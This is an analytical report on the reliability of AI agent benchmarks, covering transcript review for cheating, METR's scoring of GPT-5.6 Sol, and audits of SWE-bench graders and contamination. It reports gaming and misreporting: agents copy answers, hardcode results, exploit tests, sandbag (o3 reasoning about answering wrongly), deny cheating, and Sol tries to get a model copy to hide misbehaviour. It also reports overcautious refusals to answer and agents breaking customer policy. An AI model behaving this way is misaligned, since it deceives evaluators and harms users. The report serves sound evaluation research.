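The HAL team checked samples of flags by hand for three rubrics to estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision was 0.87 for broken instructions on AssistantBench (49 transcripts), 0.94 for broken instructions on TAU-bench (36) and 1.00 for checked answers on CORE-Bench (31). Because the CORE-Bench sample was small, the true precision there could be as low as about 0.91. These figures do not measure recall, the share of real cases that the rubrics flag.

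The team did not measure recall, because that would have required reading long transcripts that the model had not flagged. It also reported no such check for the shortcut rubric, so its examples show that shortcuts happen but not how often.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer model that flags too much, such as every solution that differs from the expected one. People then go through the flags and tighten the rubric. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewer models, and found the models much more reliable when it gave them the intended solution.

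Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that whether false alarms or missed cases matter more depends on the question. An evaluator looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can easily dismiss a few false alarms but must not miss the real case. An evaluator who wants to know whether a certain behaviour makes agents more successful has to keep both error rates low. Kirgis and colleagues also advise comparing passed and failed attempts first, since cheating that occurs only in failed attempts does not inflate the score.

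In its own review in late 2025, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault, which added 1.0 point to its score. It also found that o3 had passed two tasks after looking up a newer version of the code, which added 0.4 points. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, all 14 models tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task, and none succeeded. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

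### What HAL's transcripts showed

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench came across the benchmark's answers online. The paper describes three of them. In two, the agent carried on without the answer, and in the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the answer and set out to confirm it. The eight cases therefore probably inflated fewer than eight scores.

Agents also took shortcuts that didn't involve finding existing answers. On CORE-Bench, some reported plausible results without running the paper's code. On SciCode, some wrote fixed values where the task called for a calculation. The paper reports "multiple instances" of this but no rate.

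Agents on AssistantBench are also told not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, took this so literally that they declined to answer even when they had found the right information. Others guessed and did well. GPT-5 flagged 45% of successful answers and 67% of failed ones as not fully supported by what the agent had found. A cautious model can therefore score lower than a less careful one.

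The scaffold made this worse. The benchmark's instructions are to leave the answer blank when an agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions are to give an answer with a marker that the task failed. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader scored the explanation as a wrong answer. The paper does not report how many points models lost to either problem.

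Technical obstacles were also common. On CORE-Bench, agents encountered them in 40% of failed attempts and 11% of successful ones. On AssistantBench the figures were 56% and 2%, but that rubric covers only runs that ended without an answer, so a link with failure is almost guaranteed. Removing an obstacle would not necessarily have led to success. To test whether it would, the team would have had to restart each attempt from the point where it went wrong, which the team could not afford.

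The most worrying transcripts came from TAU-bench Airline. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer with a $1,000 budget and used the wrong payment method. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100, and GPT-5 failed to charge $50 for an extra bag. An agent that makes one of these mistakes scores zero, the same as one that gives up.

The paper lists eight of these examples without saying how often they occurred. All eight come from the discarded TAU-bench scaffold, which had test tasks in its prompt. The scaffold was part of the benchmark's official code, and the team had already spent $1,000 on runs with it when they discovered the leak from the transcripts. Seeing test examples should make an agent look better, so the leak is unlikely to have caused the mistakes. But because of the leak, the examples can't be used to estimate how often agents make these mistakes.

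Kirgis and colleagues later measured one kind of harmful action with a different scaffold. They excluded 25 of the 50 tasks because they contained errors, then looked at 13 of the rest in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break airline policy. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in to the customer.

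### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to score it, and METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the result can depend on that decision. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. Its suite of software tasks is largely its own. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

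In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model tested in the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
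| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate is far above 16 hours, so the scoring rule can change a model's ranking as well as its score.

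None of the rules shows how well Sol would have done without cheating. The first assumes it would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the last assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives a fair estimate only if Sol cheated about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts overstate its ability.

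METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, because the result depends heavily on which attempts it identifies as cheating and how it treats them. Leaving those attempts out also removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is well outside the range in which METR trusts its suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

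METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Based on these, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate for Sol.

Kirgis and colleagues reject the view that every success should count, because a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a trick may stop working after a small change to the environment. Their argument is convincing for software repair but less so for tests of dangerous abilities, where the evaluator may also want to know how well the agent can get round restrictions.

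### The study of protocol validity

An agent can also earn a misleading score without breaking any rule. Shao, Chen and colleagues examined this problem in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026). They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. The protocol includes everything between the task and the score, such as the files an agent can open and the feedback it receives. They sort the weaknesses they found, which they call exposures, into five classes.

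| Class of exposure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer source | The agent can find a published solution |
| Hidden state | The agent can reach material that the evaluator meant to withhold |
| Generation mechanism | The tasks follow a pattern that gives the answers away |
| Interaction feedback | Feedback during the attempt reveals the target |
| Evaluation pipeline | The grader gives credit for invalid work |

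A model reads each transcript together with the task's rules, the submitted work and the grader's record. To count a case, it normally has to show that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that the agent got credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using it is therefore not enough. The model also counts cases where the grader gives full marks to an empty submission, even though the agent did nothing clever to get them.

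The study covers 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. By default, Claude Opus 4.8 produced the transcripts and GPT-5.5 read them. The highest rates of misleading results were 67.0% (331 of 494) on Frontier Science, a set of science problems from OpenAI, and 66.7% (24 of 36) on AutoLab, which includes problems with well-known best solutions.

These are the only two rates in the paper's abstract, and they are far from typical. The next highest was 21.7%, for SWE-bench Verified. That was one of five benchmarks for which the team had picked out transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the rate doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. In the four remaining public benchmarks, 4.5% of transcripts (18 of 396) were misleading. In a group of internal test suites, apparently from Tencent, where several of the researchers work, the rate was 3 in 981. Those suites may be better protected, but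 outsiders can't check.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. On one AutoLab task, the agent submitted a published optimal solution and received full marks. The study calls this misleading because the transcript shows no independent search for a solution, but an engineer with the same problem would probably look up the answer too.

The case against Frontier Science is stronger. The benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can work out a result, but most of the flagged agents had found the source paper and copied from it. The 67.0% covers only attempts that passed. GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 each made 480 attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 283 of them, or 59%. If the misleading passes count as failures, GPT-5.5 drops to 99 passes, or 21%, and Kimi K2.6 drops from 44% to 13%. Unlike in METR's test, the stricter rule doesn't change the order of the models.

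The true rate on Frontier Science may be even higher. Shao and colleagues labelled 53 of the transcripts by hand, and their reading model found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms. That is a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. If these rates hold for all 494 passes, the number of real cases is about

331 × 0.94 / 0.76 = 409

or 83% of the passes. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that the reading model missed more cases than it invented.

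The study measures a shortcut's effect by subtracting the score an agent gets without it from the score it gets with it. In five cases the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap for Frontier Science is 0.447, the difference between an average of 0.850 for transcripts that closely match the source paper and 0.403 for the others. This seems to compare two groups of attempts rather than the same agents with and without access to the paper, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The five cases include a test that the researchers built to demonstrate a weakness. The cases show how large the effect can be when a shortcut works, but they are weak evidence of its size on the average benchmark.

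Kirgis and colleagues argue that transcript review would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

### What transcript review can miss

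A model that reads transcripts can make mistakes, and so can a second model used to check it. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also think that an evaluator learns more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra runs. The HAL and Frontier Science checks support the first point for false alarms. The evidence on missed cases is weaker, since HAL did not measure them and Shao and colleagues' reader overlooked about a quarter of the copying. Methods also differ between evaluators, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that the field has no standard approach yet.

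Transcripts can also be incomplete. If the harness did not save the full instructions, a reader can't tell whether the agent broke them. The model's private reasoning may be missing too, because some developers show customers only a summary of it, or none of it. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, but an outsider who uses the ordinary API can't count on that. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer questions wrongly so as not to seem too capable. From the score alone, it would have seemed not to know the answers.

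Even a model's full reasoning may not reveal cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about the cheating beforehand, and did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its written plans.

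The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR for Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents. If future models show far fewer such incidents, METR may become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

HAL and several public leaderboards release their transcripts, but few developers publish transcripts of their own benchmark runs, so readers often can't tell how a developer handled cheating. Kirgis and colleagues want publishing transcripts to become the default, with restricted access where secrecy or privacy requires it.

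## Audits of tasks and graders

A benchmark's grader determines which attempts pass, so a flawed task or grader can make a score misleading even if the outside evaluator chooses sensible settings, repeats its runs and reads the transcripts for cheating. An audit checks the tasks and the grader instead of the models.

A grader can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Let c be the share of attempts that really solve the task, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

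observed score = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a

If a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 5% of incorrect ones, a model that really solves 80% of the tasks scores 73%. A developer and an outside evaluator who use the same tests will both get 73%, so their agreement is not evidence that the tests are right. More runs would make the 73% more precise but would not correct the error. These grading mistakes also shrink the differences between models, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

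CAIS ran SWE-Bench Pro carefully, but it had to grade the patches with the benchmark's tests, and OpenAI later concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in 2024, wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

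In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests are too narrow because they require code details that the task description omits. For example, the hidden tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests are too wide and check for behaviour that the agent wasn't asked to provide. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but the tests cover all three faults that the human repair fixed. The last seven tasks have other problems.

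OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests can cause failures, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for all 500 tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4%. Tests that reject correct code should be rare among those 362, since o3 passed them consistently. Tests that accept wrong code are more likely among them because such tests are easy to pass, and an audit of failures would miss them.

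Models can pass some faulty tasks. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, but the best model on Vals AI's board scored 97.0% in September 2026, or 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of them. A strong model may sometimes guess what the tests check for, or it may have seen the answer.

### Contamination in SWE-bench

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data. In 2025, Brand and Denain rated this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified, because its projects are public and popular, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier.

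OpenAI first noticed signs of it in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, human repair and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail the tested model had revealed. In the cases rated strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed the answer in its prompts. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their repairs.

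The published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's ID, Gemini returned the substance of the task's description and repair, including the changed pattern for checking usernames, which is hard to explain without exposure to the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the human repair only deleted that comment and the code below it, so any agent could have read both in the codebase. The quotation shows that Opus had memorised the old code but doesn't show that it had seen the fix.

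OpenAI says models that have seen a task are more likely to solve it, but does not estimate how many points this adds to a score. The effect is probably largest on tasks with narrow tests, where correct code fails if it uses different names from the original solution, but a model that remembers the original passes. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks in training, stopped reporting its scores, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

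### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid. They took the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of the five had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If that rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions solved, the figure is 10%.

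OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks it counted as hard. As a share of all 500 tasks it is 16.4%, which is much closer to Epoch's 10%. Epoch's 10% is 50 tasks, and at a rate of 35% among hard tasks, Brand and Denain must have counted about 143 tasks as hard, nearly the same number as OpenAI. The remaining gap is therefore a disagreement about how many of the hard tasks are faulty, rather than a difference in which tasks they looked at.

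Chance explains some of this difference. With 14 invalid tasks out of 40, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 50%, still short of 59%. The rest may come from the number of reviewers and what they counted as invalid. Six engineers will notice hidden requirements that one reader misses, although Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. OpenAI also counted tests that reject some correct solutions, even where a good guess would pass. Both estimates can hold if about 16% of tasks have tests that reject some correct solutions and 5–10% are tasks that nobody could reasonably be expected to solve. OpenAI's count is better supported on the narrower question of how many tests are too strict, because more people checked each task.

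### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro drew objections within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Claude. Unlike OpenAI's method, random selection can also turn up tests that are too easy, and the audit found many. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require the wrong answer because they date from before the project corrected its own mistake, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

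OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first, agents built on Codex examined each project, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts several times over, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts gave a total of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall figure is about 30%.

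The faults include overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about the last of these, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' for 4.1%. Tests that check too little raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

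The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be lower, since the engineers may have called some sound tasks broken. They formed their own view of a task before they saw the filter's analysis, but OpenAI does not mention mixing in unflagged tasks to measure how often they made this mistake. A reader of the LessWrong post who audited the full set considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This fits OpenAI's result reasonably well, since "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken".

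OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Scale AI does not seem to have answered OpenAI directly. In October 2026 Scale Labs still described the public set as 731 tasks and said people had checked the tests for relevance and reliability. But Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, reports that Scale released a second version on September 22 with 642 validated tasks, 89 fewer than before. OpenAI's lower count was 200 broken tasks, so Scale must have repaired more than a hundred of these, disagreed that they were broken, or left them in. Scale reports that the original human-written fixes pass the tests for all 642 tasks. This rules out tests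 that nobody can pass, but not tests that are too narrow, because the original fix always uses the names its tests require.

SWE-Bench Pro seems to have less contamination than SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI questioned models about both benchmarks, it found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Scale also keeps a set of 276 tasks from companies' private code. In its early runs, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Either contamination of the public tasks or harder private code could explain these drops.

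### METR's study with maintainers

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects set for new code. In March 2026 METR asked four maintainers to review patches as they normally would. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

METR took the patches for the study from Epoch AI's published runs of five models, rather than running agents itself: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed every usable patch that had passed the tests, 265 by METR's count. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 tasks, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task.

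That result seems to conflict with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks. METR's sample was small and not random, but the two studies also counted different things. OpenAI counted tests that would reject a correct solution, while METR counted correct solutions that the tests had actually rejected. An unfair test does not lower a model's score if the model's patch was wrong anyway.

Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR needed a baseline. It randomly picked half of the original human patches, 47 in all, and mixed them in with the models' patches without saying which they were. The projects had accepted all of them years before, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

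After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, its figures imply that they accepted a little under 40% of those patches. Their reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the problem. The adjusted figures depend on a baseline of only 47 patches. METR's error bars leave out that baseline's standard error of almost 7 points, but this is too small to explain the gap.

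METR also found that scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers did the grading, but it treats this as weak evidence. When only the models that led at their release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR cautions that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues without help. It does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, or that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, since better prompts might fix many of the problems. The study's comparison with people is also unequal, because human developers usually get comments and revise their work, while the agents had a single attempt.

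The patches came from the setup Epoch AI used before its February 2026 upgrade, which raised scores. METR guesses that the weaker setup lowered the test scores and the maintainers' scores about equally. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rate for current models may be quite different.

### Four graders on tau2-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) compares four automatic graders on tau2-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The study covers 2,160 conversations, with three runs of each of 90 tasks for every combination of two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) and four versions of the agent's safety checks.

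The benchmark's own grader compares the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key. A company that deploys an agent has no answer key and often uses a language model to judge the transcript. Im tested such a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with and without the company's policy document. The fourth grading method is a rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it unchanged otherwise.

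The benchmark's grader and the judge without the policy gave the same verdict on 56.2% of the conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark's grader failed, while the reverse happened only 17 times. The same conversations therefore produce a score of 53% with one grader and 96% with the other. Even the 56.2% is flattering, because two graders who pass most attempts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

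κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement between a grader that passes 53.4% and one that passes 95.6% is 53.1%, which gives

κ = (0.562 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.07

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge was consistent, repeating its own verdict 98.2% of the time. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share in the whole field may differ.

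To find out which grader was right, two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all the conversations. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human labels, and its last two columns give the graders' errors in judging whether the request was handled correctly, as a share of all conversations.

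| Grader | Request (%) | Policy (%) | Data change (%) | Wrongly passed (%) | Wrongly failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Model as judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| Judge with policy document | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| Database rule | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 21.6 | 1.9 |

Of the four graders, the benchmark's own did best on requests and data changes. By the human labels, 56.8% of the requests were handled correctly. The benchmark's grader rejected about 20% of this correct work (11.2/56.8) and accepted about 16% of the wrong work (7.0/43.2). With those error rates, a real gap of ten points between two agents would appear as about six. On policy, none of the four graders beat a rule that always answers "compliant", which would be right 68.8% of the time.

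Im emphasises 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed all 11, while the database rule caught them all. The rule was certain to catch them, because Im counted only cases in which the agent had made a change that was not in the answer key, and the rule checks for such changes. A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the data. The benchmark's grader failed 40 of these, the rule 24, and the GPT-4.1 mini judges between 6 and 9.

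A stronger judge helped, but not reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of the 53 without the policy document. With the document it caught 51, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same organisation. On policy, they agreed on only 65% of conversations at first and 74% (a kappa of 0.31) after clarifying the criterion. The study's policy figures are therefore too uncertain to rank the graders. Its finding that a lenient judge can nearly double a score is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on the human labels.

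### Who should audit

Good audits take a lot of work. OpenAI's two audits involved at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers, while Brand and Denain checked 40 tasks. Developers can afford large audits, and they also have the strongest models to help find flaws.

Developers who audit benchmarks also have an interest in the result. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest published score on SWE-bench Verified, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2. On SWE-Bench Pro, Morph lists self-reported scores of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both released by July. OpenAI gave up on both benchmarks while a competitor was leading them. This doesn't make its findings wrong, since it gave examples that anyone can check and people outside the company found similar faults. But if developers audit only the benchmarks they are losing on, the faults in the others will stay hidden.

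Benchmark authors know their tasks best, and only they can issue a corrected official version. But every fault they admit damages a product with their name on it, and they have already decided that the tasks were good enough. Authors can still criticise their own benchmarks, as OpenAI did in February, although by then it had a replacement to recommend. Scale's human checks before release did not prevent the problems in SWE-Bench Pro. The reader who audited the full set says they reported the problem to Scale's code repository and got no reply.

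Outsiders such as METR have less at stake in any one score, and can ask questions that neither group has much reason to ask. They seldom have the money to check a whole benchmark, but a random sample of 100 tasks is enough to estimate the share of faulty ones to within about ten percentage points, provided the reviewers look at passed attempts as well as failed ones. The most sensible division of labour is for outsiders to check such a sample and for the authors to make the repairs. Auditors should publish a verdict for each task, so that evaluators can recalculate old scores without the disputed tasks and see whether the ranking changes, without having to run the models again.

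Epoch AI has taken the milder step of labelling SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" while keeping the benchmark on its hub and leaving the scores unchanged. It doesn't define the label there, and beside it still gives its old estimate that 5–10% of tasks are faulty. The label doesn't show whether a score is too low because of strict tests or too high because of contamination or lenient tests. For a model that scores 97%, strict tests can have lowered the score by at most three points, so the bigger worry is that the score is too high.

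## What is published and what is left out

Most third-party results first appear on leaderboards, which are quick to read but show little of how the evaluator got each score. Some evaluators therefore also release transcripts, data files and written notes. Epoch AI prints its "Flawed" label beside the scores, but much of what readers need to judge a score is harder to find or missing.

### Boards, transcripts and data files

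Epoch AI publishes more than most evaluators. For most of the benchmarks it runs itself, the board links to a log viewer that shows each exchange with the model, how the grader marked each answer and how many tokens the model used. Readers can download the scores as a CSV file or fetch them through a Python library that keeps the links between records, such as which run belongs to which model. The licence lets anyone reuse the data with credit.

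Epoch AI also publishes its task definitions, the code that sets up each benchmark. It says this code is identical or extremely close to what it ran, and it plans to link each run to an exact version later. Until then, an outsider who reruns a benchmark and gets a different score can't rule out a small difference in the code as the cause.

HAL releases complete transcripts, including every call to the model. Its team at Princeton University also writes short posts on X about newly tested models. One from September 2025 says that GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 on AssistantBench and had higher precision. Another says that o3 led ScienceAgentBench at a lower cost than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. These posts can explain results that the leaderboard only lists, but they are hard to find a year later.

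### Keeping answers out of training data

Readers can use the transcript of a successful attempt to check the grader, but it also contains the task and usually a correct answer. If the transcript ends up in a model's training data, it can contaminate the benchmark.

Epoch AI uses a CAPTCHA to block bots from its log viewer. Kapoor and colleagues encrypt HAL's transcripts and post the decryption script on the same website. Both methods are meant to stop automated collection while letting any interested person read the logs. Epoch AI's viewer is easier to use for looking at one attempt, because HAL's readers have to download a file and run the script. HAL's encryption protects copies better, since a reposted archive is still encrypted, while a page saved from Epoch AI's viewer is plain text. Neither method can stop a reader from posting the answers in readable form.

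Answers can also leak during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the HAL team, while auditing its own scaffold, found many cases in which an agent working on GAIA went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark's answers. The team now blocks the common sites. An agent that can browse and run code could presumably also download an encrypted transcript and the script that decrypts it.

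Epoch AI publishes transcripts for only ten public questions from FrontierMath, its most sensitive benchmark. Withholding the rest protects the problems, but outsiders can't see how a model reached its score. The best-known dispute over a developer's claim, about o3, involved this benchmark. Epoch AI also withholds its MATH Level 5 transcripts because of copyright discussions.

### The Evaluation Cards survey

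*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of what evaluators and developers report. It covers about 102,000 results gathered by June 2026 from 30 organisations, spanning 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came through Every Eval Ever, a public store of evaluation results in a common format. Some were converted from the output of harnesses such as Inspect, some were scraped from leaderboards, and some were contributed directly.

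Sources use different names for the same model, metric or benchmark (such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4"), so the team wrote software to match them. The team checked 200 names of each type by hand and found that the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The software may be less accurate on new results, because the team had refined the matching rules on the same data.

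Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the corpus. Most of these scores must be third-party results that nobody else has reproduced, because the developer was the only source for just 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. For GPT-5, for example, 87% of the 213 results came from outsiders.

The figure also gives every model-benchmark pair equal weight, however obscure the model or benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 41.4% of the 401 models had scores from at least two organisations.

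#### Missing settings

Reuel and colleagues checked whether someone else could rerun a test by looking for two settings in each result: the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could write. For agent benchmarks, they also required the harness, a plan of the evaluation and its limits. At least one required field was missing from 96.5% of 50,461 results, each of which was one model's score on one metric. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The evaluation plan and limits were missing from every agent benchmark result.

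The corpus had reports from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs. On average, the developers' reports included 0.0% of the two basic settings, and the outsiders' reports included 16.6%.

These figures describe the records in the corpus, which may contain less than the evaluators published. Epoch AI and CAIS both state their limits for agent runs, but on pages about their methods, where software that copies a leaderboard would miss them. The same could be true of settings in a developer's technical report, so 0.0% is weak evidence that developers never disclose them. Some temperatures may be missing because reasoning models don't let users set one, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The survey still shows that published scores rarely have their settings attached.

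The survey's figure for benchmark documentation needs more caution. Reuel and colleagues count how many of 28 fields, such as a benchmark's purpose and known limitations, are filled in, and report a median of three (10.7%). But they take most of this information from automatically written summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary score 93% and the rest 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects which benchmarks have a summary.

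#### Two figures for disagreement

The paper gives two rates, 7.2% and 51.9%, for how often parties disagreed when several of them reported the same pair. It calls the two rates equivalent, but they have different denominators.

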